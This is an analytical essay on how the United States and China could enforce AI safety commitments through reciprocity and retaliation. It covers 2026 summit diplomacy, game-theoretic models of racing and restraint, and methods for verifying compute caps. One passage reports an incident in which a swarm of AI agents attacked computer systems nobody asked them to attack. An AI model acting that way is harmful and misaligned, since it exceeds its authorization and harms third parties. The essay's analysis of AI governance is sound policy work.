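# Reciprocity and Retaliation as Enforcement for International AI Safety Commitments

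## What AI powers might promise each other, and why they would have to enforce it themselves

States use reciprocity and retaliation to hold each other to an agreement when no outside authority will enforce it. Under reciprocity, each side keeps the agreement only as long as the other does. Retaliation means penalizing a breach to deter it or end it. Governments have long used both tools in trade and arms control. A newer question is whether they could also enforce an agreement about artificial intelligence. This concerns only the few states that can build the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems or block others from building them. The United States and China are by far the most important of these AI powers.

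Suppose the American and Chinese governments agree to cap the size of training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. Eight months later, American analysts notice that a data centre in western China is drawing much more electricity than its declared work should need. Its operators may be training a model over the cap, or they may only be serving ordinary customers, as Chinese officials say. The American government has to decide how sure it is of a violation, what to do if it is sure enough, and whether its response would bring China back under the cap or end the agreement. Chinese officials would face the same decisions about a data centre in Texas. Both governments may prefer that both respect the cap rather than neither, but each would gain most by exceeding it alone, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

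### Three kinds of promise

A cap on training runs is a compute commitment, a promise to limit the computing power used for AI. A treaty clause might read: *Neither Party shall permit a training run of more than 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, on its territory or by its companies abroad.* (The number is illustrative.) Compute attracts negotiators because it depends on physical things, such as chips, buildings and power lines, that can be counted and are hard to hide completely.

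Under an evaluation commitment, states promise to test models to an agreed standard. A clause might read: *Thirty days before a developer releases a model above the agreed size, its government shall give the other Party the results of tests for the model's ability to help make biological weapons.* A state can quietly break this promise by skipping the test, letting the developer run it badly, or sending in the results of a weaker model.

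A deployment commitment restricts the release or use of models that already exist. One such commitment might read, *Neither Party shall allow the publication of the weights of a model that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help.* Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run it. Everyone would notice a breach, but it would be irreversible because no government can recall the copies.

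Because of these differences, a threat that can enforce one kind of promise may be useless for another. If China exceeds a compute cap, the United States can lift its own cap and start building. But if China stops testing its models for biological risk, it makes little sense for American developers to stop too, since their tests also protect Americans.

### Why enforcement falls to the parties

The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, hears disputes between states, but only if both have agreed to submit them, either in advance or for the particular case. The United States ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, while Nicaragua was suing it there, and the People's Republic of China has never accepted the court's jurisdiction in general. The two could still agree in an AI treaty to send disputes to the court or to a special tribunal.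 But someone would have to enforce the rulings, and both countries have resisted rulings against them. The court ruled for Nicaragua in 1986, and when Nicaragua asked the UN Security Council to call for compliance, the United States vetoed the resolution. In 2016 an arbitration tribunal under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea ruled largely for the Philippines in its dispute with China over the South China Sea. China had refused to take part and declared the award void.

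The Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China, as permanent members, can each veto them. The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or the use of force. The Council could conceivably act against a third state that trained a forbidden model, but not against the United States or China, the two states that matter most.

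Arms control treaties also commonly let a party withdraw after a few months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, this way in 2002, six months after giving notice. Neither AI power seems likely to sign a treaty about a technology this important without a similar exit. That exit limits how severe the treaty's penalties can be, because a state can leave if it finds a penalty worse than being outside the treaty. Whether it stays would depend on how it expects the other side to respond to its leaving.

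### Four ways to answer a breach

Suppose American officials conclude that the data centre exceeded the cap. They could respond in kind by suspending the same obligation, so that American developers may also train above the cap. They could retaliate in another field (cross-issue retaliation), with tariffs or tighter controls on chips. If the roles were reversed, China could restrict exports of the minerals that American manufacturers need. They could try to organise a collective response, in which the other governments along the chip supply chain, such as the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean, join them in cutting off the violator. Or they could use force, from sabotage and cyberattack up to a strike on the building. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority, and it would be hard to argue that an oversized training run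 is an armed attack.

Responses in kind and cross-issue retaliation deserve most of the attention because either government can carry them out alone, in small steps, and reverse them if the other side returns to compliance. A collective response depends on third governments with their own exports to protect, and its members have to agree again each time they want to tighten or relax it. Force between two nuclear-armed states matters mainly because a badly managed exchange of milder measures could escalate to it.

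### What the United States and China had agreed by December 2026

Official talks on AI between the United States and China began in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Later that year, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) recounts. The second Trump administration then took office, and the second round of talks never took place. A dialogue like this can stop without either side breaking a rule.

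It restarted in 2026, over three meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. At the first, in Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the two leaders agreed to open a government-to-government dialogue on AI, according to the Chinese foreign ministry. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the dialogue would set up a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". The Fudan University analysis points out that this moved the subject from the rivalry between the two states to a threat they share. It also moved the subject away from commitments that either state could breach through its own AI development, because a promise to keep models from non-state actors does not restrict what either government trains.

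In September, Chinese and US negotiators discussed AI during their trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A few days later, Xi paid a state visit to Washington. The summit produced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which nearly match. Both describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026". The White House also wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, where the Chinese text has "AI".

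The incident channel is the more concrete of the two, but many details are missing. Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define what would count as an incident. In mid-November, the public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), saw no major breakthrough in the summit, but some experts it consulted valued the working groups as a way to stop problems from escalating.

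The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. It lasted about an hour, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). In the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain "always" under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This is the closest the two countries have come to a deployment commitment, but it is shaky. It rests on Bessent's word in a television interview and does not appear in the Chinese readout. More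 than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work.

None of the three summits produced a published, binding limit on AI, a verification clause or a penalty. An American or Chinese developer could begin the largest training run in history tomorrow without breaching any commitment from the Beijing, Washington or Shenzhen summits.

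It is unclear whether the dialogue due in November took place as a separate meeting. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance it. Officials were to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither Xinhua's readout of the summit nor the report of Bessent's interview afterwards mentions a session or a result. On 24 November, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?") still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. It suggested that the dialogue next address what developers must do before they release a system, which is what an evaluation commitment would cover. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

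Earlier in the autumn, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account with links to Chinese state media, published a more ambitious agenda, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November AI dialogue will discuss"). It proposed that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control over a model. They would then settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. The last item is a proposed penalty for a breach. Such a penalty suits the incident channel better than it would suit a treaty on training runs, because a duty to report is small enough that both sides could try it and see it fail without disaster.

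### Offers with conditions attached

The case for slowing down has gained supporters inside the AI industry. In July 2026, leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo argued in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that such tools could let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. The Center for American Progress argued in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the subject should be on the agenda of the September talks.

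The most detailed offer came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for a change of mind about speed. AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI. And in what Amodei calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. "Pacing" in this essay means giving safety work and outside checks the time to keep up, without halting training. The plan has three steps, and they differ in how much each depends on others:

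- Anthropic takes in embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like that of employees, whether or not its competitors do the same.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", with due regard for how hard it is to verify compliance.

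Only the third step would bind China. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) describes that step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", a condition that would keep American restrictions on selling advanced chips in place. The same essay rejects a full stop to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not get there first. A company cannot commit the United States to any of this, and The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Trump was resisting new curbs on AI while Xi urged safeguards at the White House. Bessent says the United States is able to talk because it is ahead, which suggests that its interest in a deal could fade if either its lead or its fear of losing that lead changed.

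The Chinese government presents itself as the more willing party. Its foreign ministry says the two countries, as major AI powers, need to work together on developing and governing AI, and Chinese officials called the new dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The tone is different on technology controls. A state-media commentary, 中国经济网's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) ("Jointly promoting the healthy and orderly development of global AI"), argued that technological and trade barriers only raise the cost of innovation and reduce the room for cooperation. The Fudan University analysis calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI talks, and doubts that China would accept licences with conditions in place of fair market access. Neither the commentary nor the analysis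 binds the Chinese government, but they show how an American offer might look from Beijing.

On that view, Amodei's third step calls for restraint from China while leaving in place the chip controls, the measure China most wants removed. The US Commerce Department tightened those controls again on 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Because many chip controls are already in force, negotiators who wanted to use them as a penalty for breaking an AI agreement would first have to settle what China gets for keeping it.

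## When the threat of retaliation can keep a promise

Suppose that American and Chinese negotiators settle that bargain and both governments accept a cap on training runs. In each period afterwards, a government can end up with one of four payoffs. It gets C if both respect the cap and R if both exceed it and race. If it exceeds the cap alone and the other side does not answer in time (a breakout), it gets T, and the side that waited gets S. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma when T is above C, C above R, and R above S. In this example, the American payoff comes first in each pair:

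| | China respects the cap | China exceeds the cap |
|---|---|---|
| **United States respects the cap** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **United States exceeds the cap** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

These numbers are illustrative, and the calculations below that use them don't come from a published model. The United States does better by exceeding the cap whether China respects it (3.2 against 2.5) or exceeds it (1.0 against 0.6). Chinese officials can reason in the same way, so both countries race and get 1.0 each when they could have had 2.5. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians who developed it in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. Albert Tucker, another mathematician, later named it the prisoner's dilemma.

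### Playing more than once

Signing a treaty does not change the numbers in the table. But if the two governments face the same choice repeatedly, each can base its conduct on what the other did before. One strategy, which game theorists call a grim trigger, is to respect the cap until the other side breaks it and then race forever. A milder strategy is tit-for-tat, in which a government starts by respecting the cap and then copies what the other side did in the previous period. If a violator returns to the cap, the other government does the same one period later.

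Tit-for-tat owes its fame to the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who around 1980 invited game theorists to submit programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. Tit-for-tat was the simplest of the 14 entries and had the highest average score. Axelrod published the results and ran a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit-for-tat won again, although the entrants knew it had won the first. It never outscored its opponent in any match, because it never breached first, but it won overall by scoring fairly well with almost everyone. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod advised players not to breach first, to answer a breach promptly, to forgive afterwards and to be easy to understand.

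The programs had two advantages that governments lack. First, they received accurate information about every move. When a tit-for-tat player misreads a move by another, the two can enter a cycle of retaliation that more forgiving strategies would avoid. Second, no program could win the whole tournament with a single well-timed breach.

The general result behind these strategies is the folk theorem. If the players are patient enough and the game has no known end, some set of threats can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the least the others could force it to accept. Mutual restraint is one such outcome. So is an unequal deal in which China accepts a lower cap than the United States, provided that both still do better than in a race. Because mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, the theorem shows only that governments could hold each other to a cap.

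The threat of retaliation fails if both players know which round is the last. Neither can be punished later for a breach in that round, so both breach. Because both foresee this, neither has a reason to comply in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. As Abraham and colleagues note, mutual defection in every round is then the only equilibrium.

### How much the future has to count

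Patience can be measured by the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a government gives to the next period relative to the present one. Respecting the cap for ever is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1−δ). Under permanent punishment, a violator gets T once and R in every later period, which adds up to T + δR/(1−δ). The violator gains nothing if

δ ≥ (T−C)/(T−R).

With the payoffs in the table, the minimum weight on the next period is 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32, so a government that values the next period a third as much as the present one would keep its promise.

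Tit-for-tat has to meet the same condition, because a violator might race for ever against it too. But tit-for-tat also lets a government breach once and then come back. Over two periods, this earns T and then S, as the violator returns to the cap while the other side takes its turn above it. Respecting the cap would have earned C twice. The threat therefore works only if T + δS is no more than C + δC, or

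δ ≥ (T−C)/(C−S).

That is 0.7/1.9, or about 0.37. The milder punishment needs slightly more patience.

Both thresholds look easy to reach, even if the other side often misses a breach. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan 2026) gives the exact condition for permanent punishment to deter a breach that is detected with probability ψ, which in the present notation is (1−δ)(T−C) ≤ δψ(C−R). At δ = 0.9, a 6 per cent chance of detection in each period would be enough, since the violator risks losing 1.5 in every future period to gain 0.7 in this one. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which could start the permanent race when nobody had breached.

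Dasdan also proves that if a violator can always secure R by racing, no other threat within the game can sustain unbroken restraint where this one fails. Governments can overcome that limit with penalties from outside the game. If tariffs cut the violator's racing payoff from 1.0 to 0.4, the threshold for permanent punishment falls from 0.32 to 0.25.

### When the answer comes late

These conditions assume that the other side can respond in the very next period. Suppose instead that a breach goes unanswered for n periods, because nobody notices it or because officials argue about what they have seen. The violator collects T for n periods before falling to R, and the condition becomes

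δⁿ ≥ 0.32.

Deterrence still works with a delay of up to about ten periods at δ = 0.9, three at δ = 0.7, and only one at δ = 0.5.

Ten periods seems far too generous. If a period is a year, the American threat would deter China from running an oversized training programme even if China could hide it for a decade. The formula gives this result because the violator's payoff drops to R as soon as the race begins, even if ten years of extra training have given it a lead.

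In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that breaks its promise keeps its lead. The model has two firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a standstill) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between the two. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means developing at speed g, and each firm threatens to race for ever if it sees that the other has stopped pacing.

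A firm that secretly races for a time L before its rival can see it builds a lead of L(1−g), and the rival's response does not take that lead away. The longest delay that the threat can survive depends on how dangerous the race is. The paper's sample values (a discount rate of 3, safety research at half of full speed, and profits that respond twice as strongly to a firm's own progress as to its rival's) show how much. Put into the paper's formula with a constant risk of disaster, they give these limits:

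| Risk of disaster while ahead of safety research (per unit of time) | Longest delay at which pacing holds (same units) |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | none, even with an immediate response |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | about 0.2 |
| 0.9 | about 0.6 |
| 1.0 or more | any |

The time units don't correspond to calendar time, but the pattern is still meaningful. If the race is not very dangerous, faster detection cannot sustain the agreement, because each firm would rather race even if its rival races too. At intermediate risk, the speed of detection matters a great deal. At high risk, a firm would keep pacing even if it could hide a breach indefinitely. So the threat to resume the race deters a breach only if both sides dislike the race, and good monitoring matters most when they dislike it only moderately.

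### A race with a final prize

A lead could also be permanent. Many people expect a sufficiently advanced AI to give its owner a decisive advantage, after which the loser could no longer punish anyone. Suppose a breach has this effect with probability q, so that the violator receives T for ever, and that otherwise the usual race follows. The condition is then

δ(1−q) ≥ 0.32.

At δ = 0.9, deterrence fails once q passes about 0.65. This threshold is optimistic because it assumes permanent victory is worth only 3.2 per period. If victory were worth 10 per period, deterrence would fail once q passed about 0.16. That limit would rise only to about 0.17 for a government that cared about the distant future almost as much as the present. In an ordinary repeated game, patience strengthens deterrence by giving future punishment more weight, but here it also makes permanent victory more attractive.

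A race with a final prize is the hardest case for reciprocity, because the threat of retaliation works by taking away what the violator would gain later, and nobody can take away a final victory. Other breaches can be irreversible without giving the violator a final victory. If a Chinese developer published the weights of a dangerous model, American developers could download them too, and the United States could still retaliate.

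In a model by Abraham and colleagues, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks, has a fixed probability of arriving in each round and ending the game. Until then, both countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI progress. When AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, the threat of permanent punishment can keep both countries cautious, provided that interim returns are higher when both are cautious than when both accelerate. When AGI is likely to arrive in the current round, interim returns hardly matter and the game is close to one played only once. The threat of retaliation could therefore stop sustaining an early agreement as the technology improves, even if neither government changes its mind about the risks.

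Tit-for-tat does badly in this setting too. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulated a population of developers who imitate successful ones. In each round, a developer either spends resources on safety precautions or skips them and moves faster, risking a setback that wipes out its gains. Some developers always take precautions, some never do, and some play tit-for-tat, which they call conditional safety.

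When the race is long and the final prize is small compared with the income along the way, safe and conditionally safe developers prevail. The conditionally safe ones do better when unsafe conduct is rarely detected. But in a short race for a large prize, adding tit-for-tat does not change the conditions under which safety wins, because a developer that cuts corners in the first round is already ahead when its opponent starts to copy it. Both then move at the same speed, so the one that cut corners first stays ahead and takes the whole prize.

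Whether that calls for regulation depends on the risk. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, Han and colleagues find three zones in the short race:

- Above a setback risk of about 78 per cent, developers choose safety without any outside pressure.
- Between 33 and 78 per cent, they would all be better off being safe, but imitation drives them to cut corners. This is the dilemma zone.
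- Below 33 per cent, speed is better for the developers as a group, and forcing them to be safe would reduce welfare.

Welfare here is the developers' average payoff, so haste in the last zone is not necessarily good for everyone else.

In a follow-up, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues replaced tit-for-tat with a sanction. A safe developer slows down a rival that cut corners in the previous round, but slows itself down too. If the sanction is strong enough to bring both to a standstill, safe developers that use it have the advantage throughout the dilemma zone, because the rival never reaches the prize. If governments used the same sanction when the risk was low, it would hold back development that would have left both developers better off. The paper calls this over-regulation. Helping safe developers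 go faster avoids this in several of the scenarios.

For the AI powers, these results favour penalties that slow the violator over penalties that only let the victim speed up. Chip controls could be a penalty of the first kind, but only if they depended on whether China kept its promises.

### Why repetition can make things worse

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, June 2026), finds that repeated play makes the competition between the United States and China worse, which seems to contradict the folk theorem. Root starts with a game played once, in which mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come with an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes the competition worse.

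The disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about how one round affects the next. The folk theorem assumes that every round has the same payoffs and that both players can still punish. Those assumptions fail when one state can damage the other's programme or reach a decisive weapon first. Each additional round then adds to the risk of permanent defeat. If a rival has a 5 per cent chance per round of reaching such a weapon, the chance that it does so within twenty rounds is 64 per cent. A state that expects to be too weak to retaliate later has a reason to act now, and a preemptive strike gives it a way to do so.

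The same arithmetic can favour restraint. In the final version of the model, Root adds existential and systemic risks, such as misuse or loss of control, that accumulate as the race goes on, and finds that they could create the conditions for cooperation. If the race carried a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe per round, twenty rounds would again bring the total to 64 per cent, this time for both states. Repetition can therefore help or hurt cooperation, depending on whether the states fear the race more than they fear each other.

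### The temptation to forgive

Even if the victim of a breach can still retaliate, it may not want to, because retaliation hurts both sides. Suppose China has breached the cap and the United States is due to start a permanent race. At δ = 0.9, that race is worth 10 to each country, while a return to the cap is worth 25. Chinese officials could apologise and propose a fresh start, and American officials would have good reason to agree. But if China expects this in advance, a breach gets it 3.2 now and a restored agreement worth 22.5 after discounting. The total of 25.7 is more than the 25 it would get by complying.

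Game theorists call a threat renegotiation-proof if the parties would not jointly prefer to drop it when the time came to carry it out. Scott Barrett applied this test to environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and in later work. Like AI agreements, these treaties have no world government to enforce them, and countries that abandon one to punish a violator also harm themselves. Barrett concluded that in large groups, when the gains from cooperation are large, the punishments that the other parties would actually carry out are often too small to deter anyone. Two AI powers are an easier case because each one's restraint matters a great deal to the other.

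In one punishment that passes the test, the violator returns to the cap for one period while the victim exceeds it, and then both comply. The victim gets 3.2 in that period instead of 2.5, so it has no reason to forgive early. The violator gets 0.6, which it accepts in order to restore the agreement as long as δ is at least 0.21. This punishment deters the original breach if δ is at least 0.37, the same threshold as for tit-for-tat.

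This arrangement is harder to imagine in practice, because China would have to pause while American developers trained above the cap. No Chinese government would accept that if one such period could be decisive. Fudenberg and Koh describe a version tied to the size of the lead, in which the firm that is ahead pauses, the other races until it has caught up, and both then pace. Neither firm needs to renegotiate, because each is already doing what suits it best. But if safety research is too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

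### The case for a stag hunt

The argument so far assumes that each government would gain by breaking the agreement alone. A growing number of writers reject this assumption. They compare the situation to a stag hunt, after Rousseau's parable in which hunters must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who expects the others to stay at their posts prefers to stay too. In the notation used here, T is less than C. Political scientists have long seen this possibility in arms races. Dasdan points out that Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma, in which one state's defences alarm another, as both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt.

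Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state would prefer that nobody built superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) if it understood the risks. They accept the usual argument for racing, that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. But they say this prospect would give rivals reason to attack the project before it was finished. The winner might also lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat armies, and those who did control it could overthrow their own country's political order.

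States can also prefer mutual restraint because winning the race would gain them less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner would dominate the losers, and conclude that racing is in nobody's interest. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise call mutual restraint on frontier AI the rational choice for each state. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, make the economic argument that one country's use of an AI model does not stop another from using it. This describes commercial AI well, but it does not address the fear of a decisive military lead, which is the main reason to expect a breakout.

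In a stag hunt, a government breaks the agreement because it fears the other side will. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, but that if it holds back, China has a 20 per cent chance of building it. It considers both outcomes equally disastrous, so it builds. Evidence that China was holding back would remove that fear, but threatening to punish the United States would not.

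A government doesn't need perfect evidence that the other will hold back. The sample payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*, read in the way that fits the paper's definition of the game, are 10 for each state if both hold back, 1 for each if both race, 2 for a state that races alone and 0 for the state it leaves behind. A government with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that the other will too. This threshold is low because the payoff from mutual restraint is so much larger than the payoff from a race. If T in the earlier table fell from 3.2 to 2.0 and the other payoffs stayed the same, that game would also be a stag hunt, but each government would need to be about 44 per cent confident that the other would hold back.

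This account still relies on retaliation. Katzke and Futerman expect verification to work because a visible breach would lead the other side to breach as well. But this response needs no special resolve, since racing is the best reply to a rival that races, and further penalties add little. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

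Which game the two governments are playing depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Abraham and colleagues give a simple test for a game played once. Suppose that reaching AGI first is worth 100 and reaching it second is worth 20, and that accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent. Accelerating is worth the increase in that chance times the difference between first and second place, which is 0.2 × 80, or 16. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared damage from hasty development is less than 16, and in a coordination game like the stag hunt if it is more. In the coordination game, mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable.

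The test assumes that both governments agree on the numbers. If American officials put the damage at 30 and Chinese officials put it at 5, the United States needs only reassurance, but China would breach unless it feared the response, so an agreement built on reassurance alone would leave the United States exposed. Threats can also backfire. If both governments put the damage at 30 but each believes that the other is looking for a chance to break out, threats and precautionary controls can reinforce that belief and start the race that both wanted to avoid.

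## What each side must be able to see

In any of these games, each government needs to know what the other is doing, either to punish a breach or to be confident that there isn't one. An interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider pausing if the risks of frontier AI became intolerable. Vance said he did not know, because if Americans paused, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this problem the assurance dilemma.

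Verification means checking whether the other side is keeping its promise. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides it into two tasks, checking that the computing a state declares follows the rules and that the state has no large undeclared computing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) sorts the methods by how much cooperation they require. Some need little or no access to the suspected state, some need its permission, and some need special rules for the hardware. Permission matters because a government that has decided to cheat can also expel the inspectors. The other side would then lose its best evidence, though the expulsion would itself be a warning.

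### Compute: where the chips are

Under a compute commitment, each government would declare how many AI chips it has, where they are, and which large training runs it plans. Inspectors could start checking the number and location of chips almost immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes teams that visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody can move chips out unnoticed.

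A less intrusive method would check each chip's location by timing its replies to messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, because anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on this method.

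Both methods cover only the chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for AI agreements and split enforcement into three problems: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the first two to remain solvable even if the agreement covers smaller and smaller amounts of computing. New chips are easy to follow because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors would also need access to China's own chip factories.

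Existing chips are harder to trace. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip isn't enough to locate it. Epoch AI has matched only 15 per cent of the chips to the buildings that house them, although it looked only for large sites.

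Large data centres are hard to miss. One with the computing power of 10,000 H100s (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip) draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks unusual for a building of its size. A data centre a tenth as large has cooling equipment that resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's. One automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could conceal a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger would be difficult to hide.

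How much this matters depends on the cap. A rough calculation, which assumes that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, gives the time that a hidden site would need to complete a run of a given size:

| Operations in the run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 10 months | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 8 years | 10 months | 1 month |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |
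| 10²⁸ | 790 years | 79 years | 8 years |

Even a hidden site of 100,000 chips poses little danger under a cap of 10²⁸, the illustrative figure in the treaty clause above. If the cap were 10²⁵, a site that analysts would probably mistake for an ordinary commercial building could break the agreement within a year. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the four proposals with a strict cap set it between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷. Better algorithms push negotiators towards the lower end, because developers need less computing over time to reach the same capability. A compute agreement that is easy to verify at signing could therefore become hard to verify a few years later. Developers can also spread one training run over several sites, which is why Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings.

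### Compute: what the chips are running

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre without learning what the chips are computing. This is the problem with the data centre in western China in the opening example. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors can use measurements such as power use to distinguish training a model from running it for users when a state is trying to disguise one as the other.

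They put more weight on compute accounting. The operator logs every job, and the other side re-runs a sample to check that the log is accurate. The verifier then checks whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a violation. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. If the verifier can confirm 95 per cent of them, the remaining 44 million would allow about 6 × 10²⁵ operations at the speed assumed above, which is far below a cap of 10²⁸ but six times a cap of 10²⁵.

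Re-running a job requires the operator's code and data, which neither side wants the other to have, so it would have to happen in a data centre that both governments trust. The core of one scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is such a centre together with monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres. Baker and colleagues describe some of that hardware: sensors that measure chips' power use and taps that copy the traffic between them.

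A simpler option is to limit what a group of chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, connecting 128 chips closely together but giving the group only a narrow connection to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, which requires moving little data in or out, but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. They expect this to need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code, although inspectors would have to watch the wiring.

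A training run of 10²⁸ operations takes about ten months even on a million H100s, so frequent checks would give the other side time to act, but an annual audit could miss the whole run. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that a regime gives the other side no warning if it detects a run only after the developers have trained and copied the model. By then it may be too late to respond.

### Evaluation: whether the tests can be trusted

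The US–China dialogue was due to cover pre-release testing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), so testing is closer to the current talks than any cap on compute. Under a commitment to evaluate models, each government would declare the model, the tests and the results. If the results were due thirty days before a release, the other government would know that day if they were missing.

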